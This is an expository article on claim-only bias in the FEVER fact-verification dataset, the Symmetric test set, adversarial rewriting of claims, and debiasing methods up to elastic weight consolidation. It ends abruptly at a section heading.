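# Dataset bias and bias inoculation in fact verification: the work of James Thorne and Andreas Vlachos

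## FEVER and the discovery that its claims give away their verdicts, 2018–2019

Fact verification is the task of deciding whether given evidence supports a claim, refutes it, or is not enough to tell. Journalists do a version of it by hand. Researchers in natural language processing began trying to automate it in the 2010s with very little data. A much larger dataset, FEVER (short for Fact Extraction and VERification), followed in 2018, with 185,445 human-written claims and verdicts checked against Wikipedia. In 2019 another group of researchers found that a model could predict many of these verdicts from the claim alone.

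James Thorne designed FEVER's task and data collection and made them the core of a doctoral thesis at the University of Cambridge. Andreas Vlachos, who supervised the thesis, had in 2014 published an early fact-checking dataset of 106 claims from websites such as PolitiFact. The two built FEVER with Christos Christodoulopoulos and Arpit Mittal of Amazon.

### The task

A FEVER system receives a claim and must return one of three labels: Supported, Refuted or Not Enough Info. For the first two, it must also return the Wikipedia sentences that justify the label. One claim in the dataset is that Phillip D'Antoni directed the film *Bullitt*. The opening sentence of the film's Wikipedia article credits Peter Yates as director and D'Antoni as producer, so the right label is Refuted. In *FEVER*, Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018) avoided the labels "true" and "false" because they did not regard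 Wikipedia as the only source worth consulting. A FEVER label describes how a claim relates to particular evidence, so different evidence can change the label.

After searching for the relevant sentences, a system classifies the claim and the evidence as a pair. Thorne (2022) points out in *Evidence-based verification and correction of textual claims* that this step has the same form as natural language inference (NLI), the older task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. BERT, a pre-trained language model that researchers used for much of this work, takes the claim and the evidence as a single sequence with a separator between them. A small classifier on top converts BERT's output into a probability for each label, and training adjusts the whole network to raise the probability of the correct label. The model doesn't have to use both texts,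 so if the wording of the claim is enough to get many labels right, it will learn to rely on that wording.

### How annotators wrote the claims

Fifty annotators did the work in two stages. In the first, an annotator saw a sentence from the opening section of one of about 50,000 popular Wikipedia pages and wrote short claims, each stating a single fact. So that annotators could write more than paraphrases, the interface also showed them the first sentences of pages linked from the source sentence, which they could draw on. The same annotator then altered the claims in six ways. The guidelines illustrate the alterations with the claim "Barack Obama toured the UK", and Thorne's thesis gives the share of claims that came from each.

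| Alteration | Example | Share of claims |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | Obama visited some places in the United Kingdom | 13.7% |
| Negation | Obama has never been to the UK | 14.0% |
| Similar substitution | Obama visited France | 13.6% |
| Dissimilar substitution | Obama attended the White House Correspondents' Dinner | 13.6% |
| More specific | Obama made a state visit to London | 13.4% |
| More general | Obama visited a country in the EU | 13.5% |
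| None (the original claim) | Obama toured the UK | 18.1% |

In the second stage, annotators who had not seen the source sentence searched Wikipedia for evidence and labeled each claim. When the dataset's builders reviewed 227 finished examples, they found only four with the wrong label. The flaw that surfaced in 2019 therefore comes from how people phrase false claims rather than from wrong labels.

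A claim taken directly from Wikipedia will normally be Supported, so annotators had to change facts to produce Refuted claims. The guidelines suggested spending about a minute on each alteration, and annotators relied on a few simple methods. During trials, Thorne and colleagues noticed that most annotators had difficulty writing negations that went beyond adding "not". To discourage this, the team supplied more examples and made the interface highlight any alteration containing "not", but this was only partly effective. "Did not" was still the strongest two-word marker of a Refuted claim in the training data, and some of the phrases ranked just behind it ("yet to", "refused to", "failed to") look like attempts to negate a sentence without using "not".

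NLI researchers had already found the same problem. Annotators for a large NLI dataset, SNLI, had read image captions and written sentences that followed from the caption, contradicted it, or did neither. In 2018 two groups independently showed that the written sentence, called the hypothesis, was often enough to predict the label. As Thorne recounts, Suchin Gururangan and colleagues measured the association between words in the hypothesis and the label, while Adam Poliak and colleagues trained models on the hypotheses alone. Researchers call this pattern hypothesis-only bias, and its equivalent in fact verification is claim-only bias.

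### Predicting the verdict without the evidence

In *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) ran the corresponding test on FEVER. They trained BERT on the claims alone, and it reached 61.7% accuracy on the development set. Always guessing the same label would score 33.3%, because the three labels are equally common there. BERT's score was almost ten points above the 52.1% of the best baseline that Thorne and colleagues had published with the dataset. NSMN, the leading system in FEVER's 2018 competition, reached 69.7% with evidence.

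The 52.1% baseline comes from a full pipeline that had to find its own evidence and often found the wrong sentences. NSMN's 69.7% is almost certainly the same kind of score. The eight-point gap between BERT and NSMN therefore reflects poor search as well as strong cues in the claims, and good evidence may be worth more than eight points.

To find the cues, Schuster and colleagues ranked the phrases in the training claims by local mutual information (LMI). For a phrase w and a label l,

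LMI(w, l) = p(w, l) · log( p(l | w) / p(l) )

Here p(l | w) is the share of the phrase's occurrences that fall in claims with label l, p(l) is the overall share of that label, and p(w, l) is how often the phrase and label occur together, as a fraction of all phrase occurrences in the dataset. The logarithm is large when the label is much more common among the phrase's occurrences than it is overall. Multiplying by p(w, l) gives more weight to common phrases, because a phrase that occurs only once, in a Refuted claim, has a p(l | w) of 100% for that label but is useless.

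In the training set, 83% of the occurrences of "did not" are in Refuted claims, although only 29,775 of the 145,449 claims, about 20%, are Refuted. The label is therefore about four times as likely when the phrase appears. The published LMI is 0.001478. Dividing it by the natural logarithm of four, about 1.4, shows that roughly one in every thousand two-word phrases in the training claims is a "did not" in a Refuted claim. "Yet to" is an even more reliable sign of the label, with 90% of its occurrences in Refuted claims, but it has only half the LMI because it is rarer.

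This is damaging because the same phrases also predict the verdict in the development set, where 90% of the occurrences of "did not" and 96% of those of "yet to" are in Refuted claims. The same annotation process produced the training and development sets, so a model can score better on the standard evaluation by learning these phrases. The other labels have weaker markers. "At least" and "person who" are associated with Supported, while several of the top markers for Not Enough Info are just names, such as Will Ferrell and Wyatt Earp, that never occur in the development claims. Schuster and colleagues estimate that cues of this sort could reveal the label of about 34% of the Refuted claims in the development set, 33% of the Supported ones and 16% of those labelled Not Enough Info.

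A high claim-only score could also reflect world knowledge rather than a flaw in the dataset. Some claims are plainly right or wrong to anyone who knows the facts, and a pre-trained model such as BERT, whose training text includes Wikipedia, has learned many facts. To separate the effect of wording from that of world knowledge, the group switched to InferSent, an older sentence classifier that can start from any set of word vectors. The claim-only classifier scored 54.1% with random vectors, which carry no prior knowledge, and 57.3% with GloVe vectors, which are learned from word co-occurrence in a large body of text.

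Prior knowledge from GloVe added about three points, and a model without it still scored twenty points above chance. This is good evidence that InferSent's accuracy comes mostly from the wording of the claims. The evidence is weaker for BERT, whose further 4.4 points could come from better use of the wording or from facts learned in pretraining.

### The Symmetric set

A high claim-only score proves that a shortcut exists, but not that a model with access to the evidence uses the shortcut. Testing this requires claims whose correct label changes with the evidence. Schuster and colleagues give the natural example of the claim that the tennis player Simona Halep "failed to ever win a Wimbledon title", which was correct until she won one in July 2019. A working verifier should change its verdict once Wikipedia is updated, regardless of how strongly "failed to" is associated with Refuted.

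The group built such cases by hand. They started from a FEVER pair labelled Refuted. Its claim is that Stanley Williams stayed in Cuba his whole life, and its evidence is that he belonged to a street gang with roots in Los Angeles. They then wrote a second Refuted pair with the opposite facts. Its claim is that Williams moved from Cuba to California at fifteen, and its evidence is that he was born in Havana and never left the country. Swapping the evidence between the two pairs produces two more pairs, both labelled Supported.

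| Claim | Evidence | Label | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stayed in Cuba his whole life | Los Angeles gang | Refuted | FEVER |
| Moved to California at fifteen | Never left Cuba | Refuted | New |
| Stayed in Cuba his whole life | Never left Cuba | Supported | Crossed |
| Moved to California at fifteen | Los Angeles gang | Supported | Crossed |

(A strict reader might call the last pair Not Enough Info, since membership of a gang reveals nothing about a move at fifteen. Two people who relabelled 285 of the pairs agreed with the intended labels 94% of the time.)

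Every claim now occurs once with each label, and so does every piece of evidence. Any phrase therefore appears equally often in Supported and Refuted pairs. A claim-only model gives the same answer to both pairs that share a claim, so it can't get more than two of the four right. Researchers still use the design as a control. In *Riemannian Geometry for Pre-trained Language Model Embeddings*, Konior, Quemy and colleagues (2026) gave their classifier only the claims from the set, and it scored 0.507 on a measure where 0.5 is chance.

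Models that read the evidence did badly on the new pairs. The comparison scores below are for the Supported and Refuted claims in FEVER's own development set, with evidence supplied.

| Model | FEVER development set | New Symmetric pairs |
|---|---|---|
| NSMN | 81.8% | 58.7% |
| ESIM (an older neural network) | 80.8% | 55.9% |
| BERT | 86.2% | 58.3% |

Schuster and colleagues drew their 239 original pairs, 99 Supported and 140 Refuted, at random from cases that NSMN had labelled correctly. They wanted to see how far performance dropped on the new pairs without collecting many cases that the best system already got wrong. But this choice probably favours claims whose cues point to the right label, and pairing such a claim with new evidence makes its cues point to the wrong one. The falls in performance are therefore not an estimate of how often FEVER models go wrong on fresh claims. The performance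 of BERT and ESIM, which played no part in the selection, fell at least as far as NSMN's, which is some evidence that the selection alone did not cause the falls.

Although NSMN's 58.7% is not far above the 50% expected from a coin flip, it suggests that the model used the evidence a good deal but still too often relied on the claim instead. NSMN had labelled every original pair correctly, so if it had relied on claims alone, it would have got every crossed pair with an original claim wrong and at most one of the two pairs with the new claim right. Its score on the new pairs would then have been at most a third. Some of the remaining errors may have nothing to do with phrasing. The hand-written evidence often contradicts the real world (in one pair, Telemundo broadcasts in English), which could mislead a pre-trained model that remembers the facts.

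### Two versions of the set, and scores that do not compare

The set in the 2019 paper has 956 pairs, made up of the 239 originals and three new pairs for each. The published accuracies cover only the 717 new pairs. Including the originals would raise NSMN's score considerably, to about 69%, because they were selected from pairs it classifies correctly.

The group later released a version with additional cases, split into 708 development pairs for tuning methods and 712 test pairs for evaluating them. Schuster, Shah and colleagues' data page offers both versions. It also gives a steadier baseline for the new pairs in the first version, an average of 57.46% over five training runs of BERT without debiasing (changes to the data or training meant to stop the model from relying on the bias). *Learning from others' mistakes* (2020) reports 55.13% for its own BERT without debiasing and quotes 56.49%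 from another group.

For the later version, Thorne and Vlachos (2020), in *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* (formally published in 2021), report that an untreated BERT scores 74.77% on the 712 test pairs, about seventeen points above the earlier 57.46%. Both halves of the later version divide evenly by four, which suggests that they include the original pairs. Including them can't explain the whole increase, because a BERT that got every original pair right and 57.46% of the others would score only 68%. The additional cases, or differences in how the groups trained their models, must account for the rest.

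Scores on the two versions are therefore not comparable. A debiasing method that scores 66% on the first may be better than one that scores 78% on the second. The safe practice is to evaluate on both and treat them as separate tests, as Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020) did in *Mind the Trade-off*.

### Is FEVER worse than other datasets?

Thorne and Vlachos also measured the bias themselves, in FEVER and in two datasets of real claims that fact-checkers had investigated, Liar-Plus and MultiFC. They trained RoBERTa, a stronger variant of BERT, once on claims alone and once on claims with the accompanying text.

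| Dataset | Claim only | Claim and second text |
|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 61.50% | 88.93% |
| FEVER, two labels | 79.09% | 92.24% |
| MultiFC | 46.02% | 44.83% |
| Liar-Plus | 28.74% | 20.48% |
| Liar-Plus, two labels | 72.59% | 70.48% |

Here the FEVER model received the right sentences for Supported and Refuted claims, and the evidence added 27 points rather than eight. The exact gain depends on which sentences the model receives for Not Enough Info claims, which have no evidence in the dataset. Thorne and Vlachos took sentences from the Wikipedia page closest to the claim. In a similar comparison in Thorne's thesis, RoBERTa scored 88.54% with sentences from related pages and 94.86% with sentences from anywhere in Wikipedia, because an irrelevant sentence reveals that the label is Not Enough Info.

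Dropping the Not Enough Info claims makes the bias worse. The claim-only model covers about 42% of the distance from chance to a perfect score with three labels, and 58% with two. This fits the phrase counts, in which Not Enough Info had the weakest markers. Two-label experiments, like those on the Symmetric set, therefore use the version of FEVER with the strongest claim-only bias.

Adding the second text lowered accuracy in MultiFC and Liar-Plus. That text is not necessarily evidence. MultiFC, for instance, supplies pages that a search engine returned for the claim. FEVER is the only one of the three datasets where the second text helps, but Thorne and Vlachos judge its bias more problematic than that of the other two. The patterns in the real claims of MultiFC and Liar-Plus reflect political viewpoints and, the thesis adds, fact-checkers' choices about what to investigate. FEVER's patterns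 come from the mental shortcuts of people inventing claims for a dataset, and correspond to nothing outside it.

The argument is sound for deployment. A model that has learned that "did not" means Refuted has learned nothing useful about the world, whereas a pattern in what politicians say may at least persist from one year to the next. But a system that judges a statement by its political slant isn't verifying it either, and could do more harm, since its errors would fall on some speakers more than others. The table also doesn't test the argument, which would require training a model on one dataset and scoring it on another. A practical disadvantage of collected claims, acknowledged in the thesis, is that their bias is hard to remove, because it originates with politicians and news agencies whom no dataset builder controls. Builders do control how annotators write, and some later datasets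 started from real search questions or Wikipedia edits partly so that annotators would have less to invent. FEVER's claims already existed, so the remaining option was to change the training, as Schuster and colleagues had begun to do in 2019 by giving more weight to examples that run against the cues.

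## Adversarial tests and the first debiasing methods, 2019–2020

Thorne and Vlachos also tested FEVER systems on altered data in 2019, but they rewrote the claims instead of the evidence. They suspected that annotators had relied on a few sentence patterns, and that systems trained on those patterns would fail on claims with a different form.

### Rewording the claims

In *Adversarial attacks against Fact Extraction and VERification*, Thorne and Vlachos (2019) counted the two-word phrases in FEVER's training claims and found that "is a", "was born" and "directed by" were among the most common. They then wrote 65 rules that each match a common kind of claim and rebuild it from a template. Of these, 23 keep the claim's meaning, 19 add a simple negation, and 23 combine a negation with a new sentence structure.

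One rule turns the false claim about *Bullitt* into "There is a movie directed by Phillip D'Antoni, it is called Bullitt", which is still Refuted. Another inserts "not", which changes the label to Supported. The evidence stays the same, so nobody has to search Wikipedia again. The rules matched 2,708 development claims and produced 29,495 new ones. The table compares accuracy on the matching claims with accuracy on a sample of the new claims with equal numbers of each label.

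| System | Original claims | Reworded claims | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athene | 67.96% | 38.80% | −29.16 |
| UCL | 76.97% | 53.78% | −23.19 |
| NSMN | 71.23% | 49.18% | −22.05 |
| Papelo | 74.75% | 55.73% | −19.02 |
| Baseline with word-matching search | 50.50% | 39.18% | −11.32 |

The baseline lost the fewest points, but its score could not fall far before reaching the 33.3% expected from guessing. Athene fell close to that level because it labelled most of the new claims Supported. Two simpler classifiers that received the correct evidence still lost about twenty points, falling from 87.94% to 68.06% and from 86.93% to 66.87%, so poor search doesn't explain the losses.

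### Scoring an attack fairly

An attack can cause many errors just by producing bad claims. Thorne gives the example of a rule that turns "X is a Y" into "There is a Y called X". The rule changes "Chinatown's producer is a Gemini" into "There is a Gemini called Chinatown's producer", and getting that claim wrong doesn't reveal a weakness in the system.

Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, in *Evaluating adversarial attacks against multiple fact verification systems*, therefore checked about 100 claims from each attack by hand and used the results to define two scores. Potency measures an attack a, and resilience measures a system s:

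Potency(a) = c(a) · average over all systems of ( 1 − f(s, a) )

Resilience(s) = Σ c(a) · f(s, a) / Σ c(a), summed over all attacks

Here c(a) is the share of the attack's claims that are grammatical, correctly labelled and within the task's rules. The FEVER score, f(s, a), is the share of claims for which the system returns the right label and all the evidence the label requires.

The correction reverses the ranking of the attacks. An automatic paraphraser that swapped in related words from a dictionary database had the highest raw potency, 65.64%, but only 34% of its claims were correct, so its potency fell to 22.32%. The hand-written rules had a raw potency of 63.16% and a correctness rate of 89.5%, so their potency was 56.53%. The systems already failed on nearly half of the ordinary FEVER claims, so those claims scored 43.46% on the same scale, higher than the paraphraser's.

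The correction is rough because it multiplies the error rate on all of an attack's claims by the share that are correct, which is accurate only if systems fail as often on those claims as on the rest. They probably fail more often on mislabelled claims, in which case the paraphraser's corrected score of 22.32% is still too high.

### FEVER 2.0

The rules covered only weaknesses that Thorne and Vlachos had thought of. In *The Second Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER2.0) Shared Task* (2019), Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues describe a competition that invited others to look for weaknesses. "Builders" submitted systems, "breakers" each submitted up to 1,000 claims intended to make those systems fail, and "fixers" repaired systems using half of the breakers' claims. The organisers kept the other half for testing and checked the submitted claims.

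The breakers did more than reword claims. One team replaced dates with arithmetic, so that "in 2001" became "4 years before 2005", and wrote claims that required facts from several Wikipedia pages. Another wrote claims comparing the sizes of geographic regions, and no system returned both the right label and the right evidence for any of the 38 valid ones. The qualifying attack with the highest potency, 66.83%, used a fine-tuned GPT-2 language model to write claims from pairs of linked Wikipedia pages. The organisers' own rules scored 49.68%.

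A high FEVER score did not guarantee resilience. Papelo was the most resilient system, at 37.31%, although its FEVER score of 57.36% was lower than that of every other system except the baseline. Its resilience may have come more from a tendency to predict Not Enough Info than from a better understanding of the claims. In the earlier tests, it had given most reworded claims that label, which earns full credit without any evidence. Only one team submitted a repaired system, whose resilience rose from 32.92% to 36.61%. That team had also been a breaker and based its repairs on its own attacks, so the gain is weak evidence that the system would withstand new ones.

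None of these attacks isolates claim-only bias. Adding "not" to a Supported claim makes it Refuted and gives it the usual marker of a Refuted claim, so a model that ignores the evidence will get it right. The same model will get the answer wrong when "not" is added to a Refuted claim. Errors can also come from unfamiliar grammar, failed searches or arithmetic. Thorne and Vlachos suspected another shortcut, that models judge a claim by how many words it shares with the evidence. The Symmetric set changes the evidence instead, so it tests much more directly whether models use the evidence. In their survey *Adversarial Attacks Against Automated Fact-Checking*, Liu, Abuadbba and colleagues (2025) likewise put the two kinds of test in separate categories. They also report that fact-checkers built on language models such as Llama 3 and Mistral remain vulnerable to minor edits.

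### Re-weighting the training examples

Schuster and colleagues considered a large symmetric training set too expensive to write, so they changed how much each existing example counts. Every training example i receives an extra weight α(i), which is zero or more. For a phrase w and a label c, the remaining bias is the weighted share of the phrase's claims that have that label:

b(w, c) = Σ ( 1 + α(i) ) over claims with phrase w and label c / Σ ( 1 + α(i) ) over all claims with phrase w

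The method then looks for the weights that minimise

Σ over phrases of max over labels of b(w, c) + λ‖α‖

The first term is smallest when each phrase is spread evenly over the three labels. The second term keeps the weights from growing too large, and λ sets its strength. Training then proceeds as usual, except that each example's loss (the penalty for a wrong or unsure prediction) is multiplied by 1 + α(i).

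Re-weighting kept the same examples but cut the share of "did not" occurrences that fall in Refuted claims from 83% to 35%. This requires "did not" claims with other labels to count, on average, about nine times as much as Refuted ones.

In the 2019 paper, Schuster and colleagues report that re-weighting raised BERT's accuracy on the new Symmetric pairs from 58.3% to 61.6% and lowered it on FEVER from 86.2% to 84.6%. ESIM gained 3.4 points on the Symmetric pairs and lost 4.8 on FEVER. BERT's drop on FEVER was probably due to chance variation in a single run. When Schuster and colleagues later repeated the training five times on updated software, re-weighting raised BERT's average accuracy from 57.46% to 61.62% on the Symmetric pairs and from 85.85% to 85.95% on FEVER. They published no such rerun for ESIM.

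### Hiding the names

Suntwal, Paul and colleagues (2019) noticed in *On the Importance of Delexicalization for Fact Verification* that 31 of 34 statements containing "American Author" had the same label. They delexicalised the text by replacing names with numbered tags, so that "Singapore Airlines" becomes "organization-c1" wherever it occurs in the claim or the evidence. The tags still show the model that both texts mention the same organisation, without identifying it.

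A model trained on FEVER with these tags scored 53.59% on the Fake News Challenge, a dataset of news claims, compared with 48.86% for a model trained on the original text. On FEVER itself, the tags reduced accuracy only from 83.43% to 82.31%. Suntwal and colleagues did not use the Symmetric set, where hiding names would probably do little because it removes accidental markers such as Will Ferrell but not "did not".

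### Training against a claim-only model

Phrase counts miss cues more complicated than a phrase, but a claim-only model can learn them. In *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora*, Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson (2019) used such a model to steer the training of the main model, which reads both the claim and the evidence. After training, the main model makes its predictions alone. Two other groups proposed the same basic idea at about the same time.

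In a product of experts (PoE), training multiplies the two models' probabilities for each label y and rescales them to sum to one:

p_joint(y) = p_claim(y) · p_main(y) / Σ p_claim(k) · p_main(k), summed over all labels k

The loss is −log p_joint(correct label). If the claim-only model already predicts the correct label with confidence, the loss is small and the main model learns little from the example. Debiased focal loss reaches a similar result without combining the predictions. It reduces the main model's ordinary loss directly:

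loss = −( 1 − p_claim(correct label) )^γ · log p_main(correct label)

Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues set γ to 2. A larger value would discount the easy examples more heavily.

Suppose there are only two labels. The claim contains "did not", so the claim-only model gives Refuted a probability of 0.9, while the main model gives it 0.5.

| | Correct label is Refuted | Correct label is Supported |
|---|---|---|
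| Ordinary loss | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| PoE joint loss | 0.105 | 2.303 |
| Focal-loss weight | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| Focal loss | 0.007 | 0.561 |

The main model's updates depend on the slope of the loss, not its size. In ordinary training, the push towards the correct label is one minus the model's probability for that label, or 0.5 in both columns. Under PoE, it is one minus the joint probability, which gives 0.1 for the example that fits the cue and 0.9 for the one that contradicts it. Focal loss multiplies the ordinary push by the weight, which gives 0.005 and 0.405. PoE therefore strengthens the push from the example that contradicts the cue, while focal loss weakens the push from both examples, but far more for the one that fits the cue.

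On the Symmetric set, PoE raised BERT's accuracy from 56.49% to 66.25%, and focal loss raised it to 64.02%. On FEVER, BERT's accuracy of 85.99% rose slightly to 86.46% with PoE and fell to 83.07% with focal loss.

Utama and colleagues objected that such methods discard too much. If the claim-only model is confident and right about a large share of the examples, the main model is in effect training on a smaller dataset. Their alternative, confidence regularisation, keeps every example but teaches the model to be less sure of the biased ones. They first train a "teacher" on FEVER in the normal way, then soften its probabilities:

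softened p(y) = p_teacher(y)^(1 − β) / Σ p_teacher(k)^(1 − β), summed over all labels k

Here β is the probability that a claim-only model gives to the correct label. A second copy of the model learns to reproduce the softened probabilities. With two labels, if the teacher gives one label a probability of 95%, softening lowers it to 57% when β is 0.9, but only to 93% when β is 0.1.

Utama and colleagues also ran the earlier methods themselves, which makes theirs the fairest early comparison. Each figure is the average of five runs.

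| Method | FEVER | Symmetric, first version | Symmetric, later version |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, no debiasing | 85.8% | 57.9% | 64.4% |
| Re-weighting | 85.5% | 61.7% | 66.5% |
| PoE | 83.3% | 61.7% | 65.5% |
| Confidence regularisation | 86.4% | 60.5% | 66.2% |

PoE gained 3.8 points here instead of 9.8, and lost 2.5 points on FEVER. The two groups used different claim-only models, and Utama and colleagues trained theirs in advance, which may explain some of the gap. The 9.8-point gain is less reliable because it came without any measure of variation between runs. The methods' results on the Symmetric set are too close to rank. Simple phrase counts did about as well as a second neural network, which suggests that much of the bias these methods removed came from individual phrases.

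### Inoculation by fine-tuning

All of these methods alter the original training. Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, instead started from a trained model. They wanted to find out why models fail on a "challenge" dataset, one built to expose a weakness. They continued training on a small number of challenge examples, stopped when accuracy on the original development set had not improved for five passes through the data, and then retested the model on the original and challenge datasets. This test has three possible outcomes.

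| Original test | Challenge test | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Stays high | Rises to nearly the same level | The original training data lacked such examples, and the model can learn them |
| No change | No change | The model itself can't handle the problem |
| Falls | May or may not rise | The datasets conflict, perhaps because their labels or cues differ |

NLI models provided examples of all three. Many of them fail when a meaningless phrase such as "and false is not true" follows the hypothesis, because they associate "not" with contradiction. Training ESIM further on a hundred such examples closed more than 90% of its gap on this test without much harm to its original accuracy, so the fault lay mainly in the original training data. Further training barely helped with misspelled words, even for a version of ESIM that took individual letters as input.

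Training on a hundred examples also closed the entire gap on a test of numerical reasoning, but it substantially reduced performance on the original data. Liu and colleagues found that 35% of the test's examples contained "more than" or "less than" in the hypothesis, and that 95% of those were labelled "neutral". ESIM could therefore succeed by learning a new shortcut, and it is unlikely to have learned arithmetic so quickly. *Is My Model Using The Right Evidence?* (2021) describes a similar trade-off for claims about tables, where training on 100 to 300 altered examples improved accuracy on the altered test sets but reduced it on the originals.

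The numerical test shows why a higher challenge score can't by itself prove that a model has started to reason properly. Liu and colleagues also warn that the diagnosis is uninformative if one label dominates the challenge set, because the model will learn to give that label. The Symmetric set avoids this problem because its labels are evenly split.

### What each method requires

| Method | What someone must know about the bias | Second model | Extra labelled data |
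|---|---|---|---|
| Re-weighting | That phrases in the claim reveal the label | No | No |
| Delexicalisation | That names reveal the label | A tool that recognises names | No |
| PoE and focal loss | That the claim reveals the label | A claim-only model | No |
| Confidence regularisation | That the claim reveals the label | A claim-only model and a teacher | No |
| Inoculation | Enough to write examples that target it | No | Often a few hundred examples |

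None of these methods detects a bias by itself. Thorne notes that inoculation has the practical advantage of working on existing systems without retraining them from scratch or changing their design. But it needs labelled examples, which for FEVER meant handwritten pairs like those in the Symmetric set. This also makes scores harder to compare, because Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues assumed that they had no data from the challenge set, whereas an inoculated model has been trained on the same kind of examples as those in the test.

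## Thorne and Vlachos's 2021 method: fine-tuning with elastic weight consolidation

Inoculation can cause catastrophic forgetting, the loss of accuracy on an original task after further training on other data. When Thorne and Vlachos fine-tuned BERT on Symmetric pairs, its accuracy on new Symmetric pairs rose by twelve points, but its accuracy on FEVER fell by eight. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, trace the problem to the network's parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its output. Training on a new task changes parameters that the old task depends on, and nothing in the new data restores them.

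Kirkpatrick and colleagues proposed elastic weight consolidation (EWC) as a remedy. Others had since applied it in machine translation, where Saunders and Byrne used it to reduce gender bias in 2020. Thorne describes his thesis as the first work to use EWC for debiasing models that classify pairs of texts.

### The penalty

Many different parameter settings of a large network perform equally well, so there is probably a setting close to the old one that also suits the new task. EWC looks for it by adding a penalty for moving away from the old setting:

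loss(θ) = L_FT(θ) + Σ (λ/2) · F(i) · ( θ(i) − θ\*(i) )², summed over all parameters i

L_FT is the ordinary loss on the fine-tuning examples. θ\*(i) is the value of parameter i after the original training, and θ(i) is its current value. Kirkpatrick and colleagues compare the penalty to a spring that pulls each parameter back toward θ\*(i). The Fisher information F(i) sets the stiffness of each spring, and λ scales every stiffness by the same factor.

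The Fisher information measures how much the original task depends on a parameter:

F(i) = −E[ ∂² log p(y | x; θ) / ∂θ(i)² ]

Here p(y | x; θ) is the probability that the model gives to label y for input x, and E is an average over the original data. After training, the log-probability of the correct labels is close to a peak. The second derivative measures how sharply it curves there, and the sharper the curve, the more a small change in the parameter lowers the log-probability. The second derivative is negative at a peak, so the minus sign is needed to make F(i) positive. Thorne and Vlachos's published formula omits this sign. Taken literally, it would reward the model for moving important parameters, but the omission did not affect their experiments because they estimated F(i) from squares, which can't be negative.

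Second derivatives take a lot of computation for a model like BERT, which has about 110 million parameters. Thorne and Vlachos instead used 2,000 of the original FEVER examples. For each example, they calculated the slope of the log-probability of the correct label with respect to each parameter and squared it, then averaged the squares across the examples. They repeated this before each epoch (a full pass through the fine-tuning data), whereas Kirkpatrick and colleagues computed the Fisher information when the network switched tasks.

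Suppose that λ is 10⁷, the value Thorne and Vlachos settled on, and that fine-tuning shifts two parameters by 0.01 each. The parameters' Fisher values, chosen here for illustration, are 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁹.

| Fisher value | Calculation | Cost of the shift |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | ½ · 10⁷ · 10⁻⁶ · 0.01² | 5 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 10⁻⁹ | ½ · 10⁷ · 10⁻⁹ · 0.01² | 5 × 10⁻⁷ |

Shifting a thousand parameters like the first would add a penalty of 0.5, close to the loss of 0.693 for guessing between two labels. The penalty for shifting a thousand like the second would be almost zero, so fine-tuning mostly changes parameters of the second kind.

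Setting every F(i) to 1 turns the formula into L2 regularisation, which penalises changes to all the weights equally. Kirkpatrick and colleagues tried this on a series of tasks with handwritten digits. The network stayed fairly accurate on the first task, but the penalty left its weights little room to change for the second.

### The experiment

Thorne and Vlachos trained BERT, RoBERTa and two versions of ESIM on FEVER. One version of ESIM used GloVe word vectors and the other used ELMo vectors, which change with a word's context. They trained each model from five random starting points and averaged the results. They fine-tuned the models on the development half of the later Symmetric set, about 700 pairs, and tested them on the other half.

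They compared plain fine-tuning, fine-tuning with L2, fine-tuning with EWC, and merging, which added the 700 pairs to FEVER's training data and trained the model once on the combined set. They chose the learning rate, λ and the number of epochs by five-fold cross-validation on the fine-tuning pairs, without considering accuracy on FEVER. For BERT, fine-tuning took 2 minutes and 20 seconds on a single graphics card, plus about 25 seconds for each Fisher estimate.

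| Model | Test data | Untreated | Merged | Fine-tuned | With L2 | With EWC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESIM, GloVe | FEVER | 79.94% | 79.57% | 70.78% | 73.29% | 74.64% |
| | Symmetric | 68.37% | 69.35% | 74.21% | 73.34% | 73.20% |
| ESIM, ELMo | FEVER | 80.15% | 80.33% | 76.45% | 73.72% | 78.09% |
| | Symmetric | 64.04% | 66.46% | 68.68% | 70.31% | 69.16% |
| BERT | FEVER | 86.88% | 86.87% | 78.82% | 79.90% | 82.23% |
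| | Symmetric | 74.77% | 79.24% | 87.07% | 86.66% | 85.11% |
| RoBERTa | FEVER | 88.12% | 88.11% | 82.51% | 83.14% | 85.12% |
| | Symmetric | 78.34% | 87.03% | 91.01% | 90.98% | 89.63% |

EWC prevented a little under half of the forgetting in BERT and RoBERTa, and both models kept more than 80% of the gain on Symmetric pairs. This is a useful improvement, but BERT still lost 4.65 points on FEVER and RoBERTa lost 3.00. Thorne and Vlachos write that EWC "minimizes" catastrophic forgetting, which is too strong a word for losses of this size.

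Thorne and Vlachos also state in the published text that regularisation did not significantly reduce accuracy on the Symmetric set. The table contradicts this for BERT, whose fall from 87.07% to 85.11% under EWC lacks the symbol used to mark non-significant losses. A t-test on the published means and standard deviations gives a p-value below 0.001. *Avoiding catastrophic forgetting in mitigating model biases in sentence-pair classification* (Thorne and Vlachos, 2020), the first version of the paper, explicitly made an exception for BERT.

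The two versions also differ on L2. The first reports no significant reduction in forgetting, while the published one reports a significant reduction for every model. The published claim can't be right for ESIM with ELMo vectors, because L2 left it almost three points worse on FEVER than plain fine-tuning did. For BERT and RoBERTa, the same t-test gives p-values of about 0.2 and 0.5, which agree with the first version. EWC's advantage over L2 on FEVER is significant for both models, with p-values of about 0.02 and 0.04.

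It is less clear how well Thorne and Vlachos tuned L2. They searched for λ between 10⁶ and 10⁸, which suits EWC because Fisher values are tiny. Under L2, with λ at 10⁷, shifting a single parameter by 0.01 would add 500 to the loss, so the parameters could hardly change. The model trained with L2 must have used much smaller values of λ to learn as much as it did, but the paper's list of settings doesn't include any for L2.

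### Merging the data instead

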